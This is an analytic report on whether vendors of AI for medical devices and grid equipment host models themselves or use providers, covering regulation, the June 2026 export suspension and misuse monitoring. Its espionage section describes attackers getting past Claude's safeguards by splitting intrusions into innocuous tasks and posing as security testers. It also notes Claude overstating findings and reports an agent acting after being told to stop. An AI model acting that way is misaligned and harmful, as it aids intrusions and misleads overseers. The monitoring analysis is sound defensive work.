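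Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, a telemedicine trade group, supports change control plans and wants manufacturers to be accountable. Healthcare organisations also want technology companies to be accountable for how the devices perform, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This argument is less clear-cut when one company makes the device and another makes the model, because the device manufacturer knows the clinical task but only the model's developer knows what went into an update.

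Manufacturers disagree about how urgently they need new guidance. Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that new guidance would be helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's said that leadership from the FDA mattered most. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, had argued that the agency's existing powers were enough, and the American College of Radiology had disagreed (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

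There is little precedent. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. However, Innolitics describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as an LLM-enabled device. It says the product converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the two sources may define "generative AI-enabled device" differently. Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance on them several years after its 2021 action plan.

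### Europe and third-party components

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has much the same effect as the American rules. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess devices. The manufacturer must tell that body about any substantial changes it plans to make to its quality system or range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must also approve any change that could affect safety or performance. These requirements are hard to meet if a provider can update the model overnight.

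The regulation, as adopted in 2017, had no direct equivalent of the FDA's change control plan. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This helps manufacturers that plan their own updates much more than those whose provider decides what to change.

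Manufacturers in both markets commonly follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. Its category "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) includes generally available software not developed specifically for a medical device. A general-purpose language model fits that description whether the manufacturer rents access to it or downloads it.

The standard allows SOUP, but the manufacturer must record each component's name, maker and exact version, and plan how to handle upgrades, fixes and obsolescence. For software that could injure someone, the manufacturer must also specify what each component must do and what hardware and software it needs, and review any published list of its known faults.

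If a provider changes a hosted model without changing its name, the manufacturer's version record becomes unreliable. Pinning the hosted version solves this if the provider leaves that version unchanged, and self-hosting the model file solves it completely. But having the file doesn't help the manufacturer learn where the model came from, and few developers publish a list of faults that a hospital supplier could use. A self-hosting manufacturer also has to track more components, including the inference server and its many software libraries.

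### Freezing the faults

A pinned model keeps its faults along with its tested performance. Suppose the discharge-summary company discovers that its model sometimes leaves out a warning about kidney function. A provider that hosted the model might correct this in its next release, and the company would have to test the correction. If the company hosts the model itself, it has to find a better version, fine-tune the old one or add a check around it. That takes time and staff and might require another regulatory submission, so the company may be tempted to leave the fault in place.

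A frozen model can also become less safe as medicine changes. If regulators issue a warning about two drugs next year, the weights will not contain it. Under the FDA's proposed benchmarks, false confidence about outdated information would count as a safety failure, so a device could pass this year and fail later without changing. The company could add the new warning to the documents the model searches, but it would have to test that change too. Duties to patch security flaws can also force changes.

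The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. If it did, freezing a model would be less of an advantage, because every manufacturer would need the tests and staff to catch a decline in performance. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, which would bring work to firms like it. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

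The company could keep its pinned model in service while it tested a possible successor in shadow deployment, and include the replacement in its change control plan from the start. It could do this whenever it had the staff and computing power if it hosted the weights itself, but only while the provider kept both versions running if it used a hosted model.

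## Data location laws and the risk of losing access to a model

Governments can affect a vendor's use of a hosted model by controlling where the vendor's data goes and who may demand a copy, or by making the provider switch the model off. Data laws rarely forbid hosting, though some public buyers in Europe will accept only a provider outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts. Losing the model seemed a remote risk until June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for every customer. A vendor running downloaded weights would have been unaffected, but it would still need someone to release the next model and its own government to keep allowing the current one.

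### Storage, transfer and foreign orders

Companies use the phrase "data sovereignty" for several legal requirements that affect hosting differently. Some laws require data to stay in a particular place. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data inside the country, and to pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. Since 2023, Florida has required healthcare providers that use certified electronic record systems to keep any patient information they store off site within the United States, its territories or Canada. A hosted model can comply with such laws if the company hosting it runs it in a permitted location. But hosting companies often offer their newest models in only a few regions, and some send requests elsewhere when local machines are busy.

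The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area but does not require the data to stay there. A company can send data to a country whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, or it can use standard contract terms and check that local law does not undermine them. The Commission's 2023 adequacy decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, and an appeal followed. The Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance, so a cautious buyer would not treat the current one as permanent.

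Suppose the relay maker is American and sells its maintenance assistant to a utility in Germany. GDPR covers the technicians' names, questions and chat logs because they are personal data. It does not cover substation diagrams, but the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to protect non-personal data held in the EU from unlawful demands by foreign governments. European regulators can treat remote access to personal data as a transfer out of the EU. If a support contractor in Texas opens a chat log on a server in Frankfurt, the company needs a legal basis for that, whether the server runs a closed or an open-weight model.

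France goes further for some public buyers. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants cloud services a qualification called SecNumCloud, and since 2022 the criteria have included protection from foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and store and process the data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. A 2024 French law requires state bodies that use commercial clouds to protect particularly sensitive data from access by non-EU authorities, and choosing a SecNumCloud service is the obvious way to show compliance.

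An API that OpenAI or Anthropic runs directly could not meet these criteria, even from a data centre in Paris. But SecNumCloud restricts who operates a service much more than whose technology it uses. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, obtained the qualification in December 2025 for a cloud built on Google's technology. A qualified cloud could also host an open-weight model for the relay maker, so the French criteria give open weights an advantage over American APIs without requiring anyone to self-host.

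### Why a regional data centre may not be enough

The French criteria are partly a response to the US CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to give prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland. The Act requires a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, wherever the data is stored. It therefore covers data that an American provider keeps in Frankfurt, and it may also cover data held by a European provider that does enough business in the United States.

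Under the Act, US officials need a warrant or another legal order to obtain data from foreign servers, and the provider can challenge it in court. But under GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself make a transfer lawful unless an international agreement supports it. A provider could therefore have to break one country's law to obey the other's. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened.

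US prosecutors will seldom seek a German utility's relay settings, so the risk to the relay maker's customers is probably small. But customers find the risk hard to measure, so some prefer to exclude it by contract.

Zero data retention reduces the exposure, since a provider cannot hand over prompts it no longer has, but providers do not always offer it. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5, one of the models it disabled in June, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company uses the data to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and admits that the policy carries "real costs" with customers. A buyer that wants the provider to detect misuse may have to let it store prompts that a court can order it to hand over.

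Self-hosting solves this only if the model runs at the German utility and the relay maker has no remote access, because then the relay maker has no logs to produce. If the relay maker ran an open-weight model for the utility in its own building in Ohio, a US court could order it to produce the logs.

### Patient records and HIPAA

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, is a weak reason to self-host. It allows a hospital to give patient records to an outside company that works on its behalf if the two sign a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the company may use the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches, and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the records if it can.

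The maker of the discharge-summary software therefore needs two agreements, one with the hospital and one with the model's provider. The large providers offer such agreements for their business services, but generally not for consumer chatbots. An agreement is needed even when the data is encrypted, because the US health department's guidance treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. The same guidance allows storage abroad as long as the hospital considers the extra risk, so any requirement to keep records in the country must come from another source, such as Florida's law or a state contract.

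If the software company ran its own model, it would drop the second agreement and keep the first. It would drop both only if the model ran inside the hospital and none of the company's staff could see the records.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was generally available. Mythos 5 had certain safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

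On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

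The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the tip came from a researcher at Amazon and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, declined to confirm this and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

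On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The letter did not mention Fable 5. A large utility might therefore have regained access to the stronger model while a supplier that had built its product on Fable 5 was still waiting for access to it.

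Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks, deal with them, and cooperate with the government.

### Whether access is an export

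Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

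Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets the department require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

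Both are open to objection. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered weights, which fit export law more easily because they are files that someone can carry abroad. The military-intelligence rule does fit a model that can find and exploit software flaws, but it concerns particular countries, and it is hard to see how it justifies requiring a licence for an engineer in Canada.

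The department's boldest step was to treat access to a model as a "release" of it, even though the weights never leave the provider's machines. This reading departed from the department's own published opinions on remote software, and the pending Remote Access Security Act suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power. If the letter was right, a US company could commit an export violation by letting a foreign employee in its own office query the model.

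Lutnick withdrew the letter before any court had ruled on the theory. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal gave a judge less reason to decide the case. Lutnick didn't concede the legal point. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

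The government could therefore quickly do it again. Kessler told the House hearing that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process in the president's June order on AI. Under that process, developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. Another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, limited a launch to such partners on 26 June at the government's request. If this becomes routine, a small vendor's customers could get a new model weeks before the vendor does.

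### What vendors did afterwards

A vendor could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig warned of software that automatically moves to the newest model and of other companies' tools that call the model in the background. The firm also said that before switching to another Anthropic model, a customer might have to repeat its validation or check its sector's rules. For the relay maker, that could mean a few days of testing while technicians went back to searching the manual. The discharge-summary company might need months of tests and a new FDA clearance. In that case, the 18-day outage, about 5% of a year, would have ended long before the replacement was ready.

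Little public evidence shows that infrastructure vendors changed their buying as a result. Most of the visible reaction came from suppliers. According to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have trained its model beforehand, but Lawfare says the timing was no coincidence, and that may be true of the marketing.

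Foreign buyers seem to have become more nervous. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Politico report that executives were "unnerved" by the order and feared it would hurt a US programme to sell American AI abroad. Saif Khan, an AI policy specialist, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Neither source is evidence that anyone made a purchase. Use of open-weight models on Vercel's gateway rose over a period that includes the suspension, but the rise began earlier and the gateway data do not measure self-hosting.

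The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the most relevant inquiry on 20 November, jointly with the House's select committee on China. It found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because of their cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best closed models. It questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a coding tool. The finding is only weak evidence that fear of losing access is a minor motive, because an electrical supplier might care more about continuity than a food delivery company does.

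Fear of being cut off would still be a reasonable motive, since few utilities would accept an 18-day outage in anything they relied on. A vendor with one inference server and no spare parts could lose as much time to a failed processor, but it would have more control over that risk because it could buy a second server.

### How dependable downloaded weights are

Three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum article that compares open weights to ownership. This concentration makes a cut-off more damaging. The comparison to ownership holds well for a copy that a vendor already has, since neither Z.ai nor any government can remotely disable GLM-5.2 on the relay maker's server.

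A vendor's right to keep using a model also depends on its licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Other developers are becoming more restrictive, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A vendor should store the licence it accepted alongside the weights, in case the developer later offers the model on different terms.

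A vendor that has a copy of one open-weight model has no right to the next one. Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open weights with its Llama series, but in April 2026 it kept Muse Spark, the first model in its new series, closed. It has since released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models for its own hosted service, although *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) still lists Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. Both companies have moved towards giving away some models and renting out others. They can do this at any time without breaking a promise to people who downloaded earlier models.

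China's government may also limit what its companies release. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign use of their strongest models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which developers freely release basic models, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones for use inside China.

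In October Beijing unexpectedly proposed new export controls on AI, and foreign users began to worry about losing access to Chinese open models. Such controls could not recall existing downloads, but they might keep a developer from releasing its next model abroad. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is not cutting off supply now but is making clear that it can.

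*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes that China's open-weight releases have continued, although people have predicted a retreat since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

American policy could also reduce the supply. In November the US government issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. American laboratories are making it harder for Chinese companies to train on the outputs of American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined effect on Chinese developers as severe.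 These developers may release weaker models or start charging for their good ones.

One alternative for a vendor is Beam, an American open-weight model with 501 billion weights that Reflection released in October. At one byte per weight, it would just fit on a server like the Bonn hospital's. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need five such servers. A small vendor may therefore lack the hardware to run the strongest open-weight model, even if it is free to download it.

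The harm from a shortage would depend on what the model is used for. The relay maker's assistant finds pages in a manual, and a model that does this well in 2026 should still do it well in 2030. A utility that uses a model to investigate attacks would be affected much sooner, because the attackers' models would keep improving.

### US policy on Chinese models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so an American vendor's supply depends heavily on what the US government allows. As of early December 2026, there is no general federal ban on private US companies running them. US officials were reportedly considering one in July, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that they had not imposed it by mid-October. The House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending "durable rules" on 20 November.

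Existing and proposed restrictions mostly concern government purchases. Defence contractors are already barred from using DeepSeek's models in Pentagon work. The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would direct the Pentagon to stop buying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai). Section 1651 would also cover derivative models, which are made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing a restricted model, or by training on its outputs. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version that the full House had passed by mid-October with the one from the Senate's armed services committee. The two chambers must agree on a text before any of it becomes law.

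The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar all federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. If the relay maker built its assistant on Qwen, it could still sell the assistant to private utilities but not to a federally owned one. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

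Zhipu, which develops GLM, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The listing does not prohibit an American vendor from running GLM, because downloading the model from Zhipu is not an export to Zhipu. It could matter if the vendor wanted paid support and had to send Zhipu controlled technology.

Cheung and Wang say that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. That claim seems right for export controls but too strong in general. The Commerce Department can also block dealings in information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky had to stop selling to American customers and, about two months later, stop sending them updates. Customers could lawfully keep using the copies they had, but antivirus software soon loses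 its value without updates. Under a similar order against a Chinese AI developer, the relay maker would still have a working model but no lawful way to get fixes for it.

A stricter government could order companies to remove models they had already installed. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committee adds that models are harder to trace than radios, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Swapping a weights file costs far less than replacing equipment on a phone mast, but replacing a model in a cleared medical device or an audited substation would still take months of testing.

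A vendor can prepare for most of these events in the same way, whichever model it uses now. It can record the origin of every model in its products, including those its suppliers fine-tuned. It can also keep a second model ready, from a different country or provider, and run both through the same tests each time the product changes. For the relay maker, the cheapest version might be a hosted model for daily use and a small American open-weight model on a server in the substation, which a technician could use as soon as the hosted model became unavailable.

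## Who can see misuse and accidents when the model runs on site?

When a model runs on a vendor's or an operator's own machines, its developer sees none of the traffic, so the people on site have to notice misuse themselves. This loss of monitoring matters less for regulated vendors than the general argument about monitoring suggests, because many of them would have asked a hosted provider not to keep their data anyway. Monitoring also catches few wrong answers, which are probably a more common danger than misuse with a maintenance assistant. Outside medicine, companies often have no duty to tell a public authority that an AI system gave a wrong answer.

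### How a provider looks for misuse

Monitoring begins with classifiers, programs that score each prompt and answer for signs of prohibited use. Microsoft checks text on its Azure service for harmful content in real time and filters it according to set thresholds. The provider does not need to store anything for this step.

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split into ordinary-looking tasks. Providers therefore keep traffic, commonly for 30 days, and look for links between sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples of what may show up only in linked requests: a user who repeatedly probes the safeguards, several accounts working together, or an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

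Staff then read some of the flagged conversations to separate real misuse from false alarms. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem. It can suspend the service if the abuse is severe or continues.

Providers also use their findings to improve their classifiers, and sometimes publish them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and updated its classifiers after studying those accounts. A vendor that hosts its own model can install a classifier and have someone review what it flags, but the vendor can't learn from other companies' traffic.

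### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its model, Claude, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

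The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, making several requests a second at peak. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, its staff traced the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

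A chemical company on the target list could at most have seen an intruder in its own network. It could not have known that the same group was attacking about 30 organisations, and it had no power to close the group's accounts. This is good evidence that a provider can find things no single customer can. But the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which acted only after some intrusions had succeeded and could see only what the group did with Claude.

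The case is weaker evidence on whether a relay maker should host its own model. Anthropic was monitoring the attackers as its customers, and their victims need not have used Claude. If the relay maker hosted its own model, it would lose only its provider's monitoring of its own account. Anthropic would still monitor its own service for attackers and could still warn the relay maker about them.

That monitoring matters most when someone steals the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic eventually disrupted the operation. Self-hosting removes that monitoring. It can also remove the risk, because a model on an isolated network in a substation has no key that would work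 from the internet, but the risk remains if the self-hosted server accepts requests from the internet.

### What regulated customers can already switch off

Under zero data retention, the provider can still run real-time classifiers but has no history to search. The largest providers have all offered something like it to selected business customers, and in 2026 they began to restrict it for their strongest models.

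Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that customers must arrange the older form of zero data retention with the sales team. Even then, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. The arrangement also does not cover every feature. If the relay maker uploaded its manuals through the file storage feature, nothing would block the upload, and Anthropic would keep the manuals until they expired or the relay maker deleted them.

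Anthropic's newest models have stricter terms. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule that began with Fable 5 now applies by default to six models, including the 5.2 versions released in November 2026.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the data retention requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. She also says that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and GDPR. That overstates the law, since GDPR allows a company to have an outside processor store personal data for a limited time and a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the difficulty more convincingly. Each time a company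 adds a vendor that holds data, it has to notify its own customers, update its contracts, and satisfy its internal rules on storage and audits.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer's reviewers, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data.

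While the system is rolling out, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, but only for internal business applications. The relay maker's assistant is a product for other companies, so it would need separate terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Customers can apply to have their prompts and answers left out, but they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this option from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. It can then keep the content encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires it. Alternatively, where necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep flagged content and have staff read it. OpenAI also offers a system similar to Anthropic's, called Private Safety Processing. The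 customer stores the content, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

Microsoft's Azure service has kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to a Microsoft employee on the company's help forum (Singh, 2025). Customers can apply to modify this monitoring only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, so a small vendor might not qualify. Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria. Google has also logged prompts to its Gemini models to detect abuse, and has let some business customers apply for an exemption. When Google hosts an Anthropic model with 30-day data retention on its Agent Platform, the stored data stays in Google's environment.

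A regulated vendor that runs the model itself gives up real-time classifiers and the provider's power to suspend an account. If it would otherwise have insisted on zero data retention, it does not lose a searchable record or a human reviewer, because it would have had neither. Newer arrangements let a provider search for patterns without holding the data, so a self-hosting vendor now gives up that search too, unless it builds its own.

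It is hard to say how much the searching adds. Anthropic's September report covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and all its cyber cases involved older models, which the 30-day rule does not apply to. Anthropic can evidently find serious attacks without compulsory retention. But criminals with ordinary accounts are unlikely to have negotiated zero data retention, so these cases are weak evidence of what Anthropic misses among customers who have.

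### What people on site can see

An operator can keep fuller logs than most providers would. For the relay maker's assistant, a useful entry would contain the technician's name, the time, the question, the answer, the exact model version and the pages the software retrieved. The utility can then compare the entry with its own records, which no provider has. If a contractor asks which settings would leave a line unprotected, the utility can check whether he had a work order for that line and whether anyone changed the relay that afternoon.

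Someone still has to read the logs. Suppose 40 technicians each ask ten questions a day and a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them. A supervisor would get two false alarms a day, or about 500 in a working year. That is manageable, but if real misuse happened once a year, the supervisor would have to stay alert through hundreds of false alarms to catch it. The person misusing the model might also be the supervisor, or the administrator who can delete the logs. Keeping a copy on a separate system that neither can alter would help.

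The utility cannot compare its logs with other companies'. A contractor who works for five utilities could ask each one's assistant for the diagrams of a different substation on the same transmission route. Each request would look normal on its own. The relay maker could notice the pattern if it ran one model for all five utilities, but not if each utility ran its own copy and shared nothing.

A hosted model would not automatically solve this. Its provider would receive the questions through the relay maker's account and might not know which person or utility sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI also do not explain in their announcements how their software would link different customers when each customer keeps its data in separate storage.

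| Arrangement | Who could notice one suspicious request | Who could notice a pattern over weeks | Who could notice the same person at several utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with ordinary logs | Provider | Provider | Provider, if the relay maker identifies users |
| Hosted, with zero data retention | Provider's classifiers | Relay maker or utility, if it keeps logs | Relay maker, if it keeps logs |
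| Hosted, with logs in the customer's storage | Provider's classifiers | Provider's software and the customer's reviewers | Relay maker, if it holds the logs for all of them |
| Self-hosted by the relay maker for all utilities | Relay maker | Relay maker | Relay maker |
| Self-hosted at each utility | Utility | Utility | Nobody, unless the utilities share what they find |

The relay maker could partly fill the gap in the last row by borrowing OpenAI's idea. Each week, the utilities could send it a short list of alerts from their servers, with the category, severity and a coded user name but none of the conversation text. The relay maker would need the utilities' agreement and a consistent way of coding names. Before its staff could read a flagged conversation that contained substation diagrams, the utility would have to authorise them under the grid standards.

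### Wrong answers are harder to spot than misuse

Monitoring finds insiders because their misuse often differs from normal work in subject, timing or volume. A wrong answer to a legitimate question doesn't stand out like this. If the assistant recommends a pickup current of 600 amperes where the relay needs 800, nothing in the number would trigger a classifier for harmful content. The provider's staff would probably miss the error too if they read the exchange, because they don't know the power line.

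Anthropic's investigators found that Claude had often overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. But they learned this by closely investigating a serious attack, and no provider will investigate a routine maintenance query that closely.

A utility has a better chance of catching a wrong answer, because it can check the answer against the manual, a second engineer's calculation or the relay itself. It can then use logs to help find out whether the technician misread the answer, the software retrieved the wrong page or the model made up a figure. If other customers allow it, the vendor can search their logs for the same fault.

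Provider-side monitoring is a reasonable argument for having the provider host the model when the main worry is a malicious insider or a stolen account. It is a weak argument for guarding against mistakes that look plausible, where the money would be better spent on tests and a second check before anyone changes a setting.

### The allied guidance on AI in operational technology

The US and Australian cyber agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance in December 2025 on using AI with operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also worked on it. The guidance is for operators, but much of it concerns what they should demand from vendors.

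An operator should ask its vendor which AI features a product contains, where the models came from and where they run. The contract should settle whether the vendor may train on the operator's data, and the operator should be able to turn AI features off. A vendor that finds signs its AI can give improper advice should tell its customers, as it would about a security flaw. For the relay maker, that would mean writing to all its utility customers when one of them discovered a dangerous answer.

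The agencies ask operators to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and record the AI's actions under an identity separate from any person's. They want operators to know how often a system raises false alarms compared with real ones, which the supervisor with two alerts a day would need to know. They also want a person involved before AI changes how equipment runs, and a way to fall back to manual or conventional control. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments.

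The guidance gives some support to vendors that favour self-hosting. It advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially ones hosted by outside parties, and recommends asking whether a product can work on the premises or without a constant internet connection. But it also discusses security clauses for cloud contracts, which suggests that the agencies don't expect operators to avoid the cloud. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. A hosted assistant that reads exported event records could fit that design.

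All of this is voluntary, and the agencies say the guidance imposes no requirements. A vendor can fairly cite it as good practice, but not as a rule requiring on-site AI.

### Reporting a mistake when nobody broke in

If the assistant suggests a trip setting that is too sensitive and a technician enters it, the relay could cut off a healthy line even though no one has attacked the system.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to require covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Reports under the Act are voluntary until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026, so an operator should confirm that a final rule is in force before treating those deadlines as binding.

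CIRCIA would probably not cover the bad setting in any case. The law defines an incident as something that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority", and the technician had authority to change the relay. That would change if an attacker had planted the wrong figure in the manual or tampered with the model file. The utility might not know whether there had been an attack until it investigated, which is another reason to keep the logs.

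The grid has other reporting rules that depend on the physical effect. Utilities must review the operation of many protective relays and report wrong operations, with their causes, to NERC every quarter. The utility here could report the cause as an incorrect setting without mentioning that an AI system had suggested it. The Energy Department also collects reports of large disturbances, such as the loss of power to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. Regulators would learn about each event, but they could receive 20 such reports without discovering that the same assistant's suggestions had led to all of the events.

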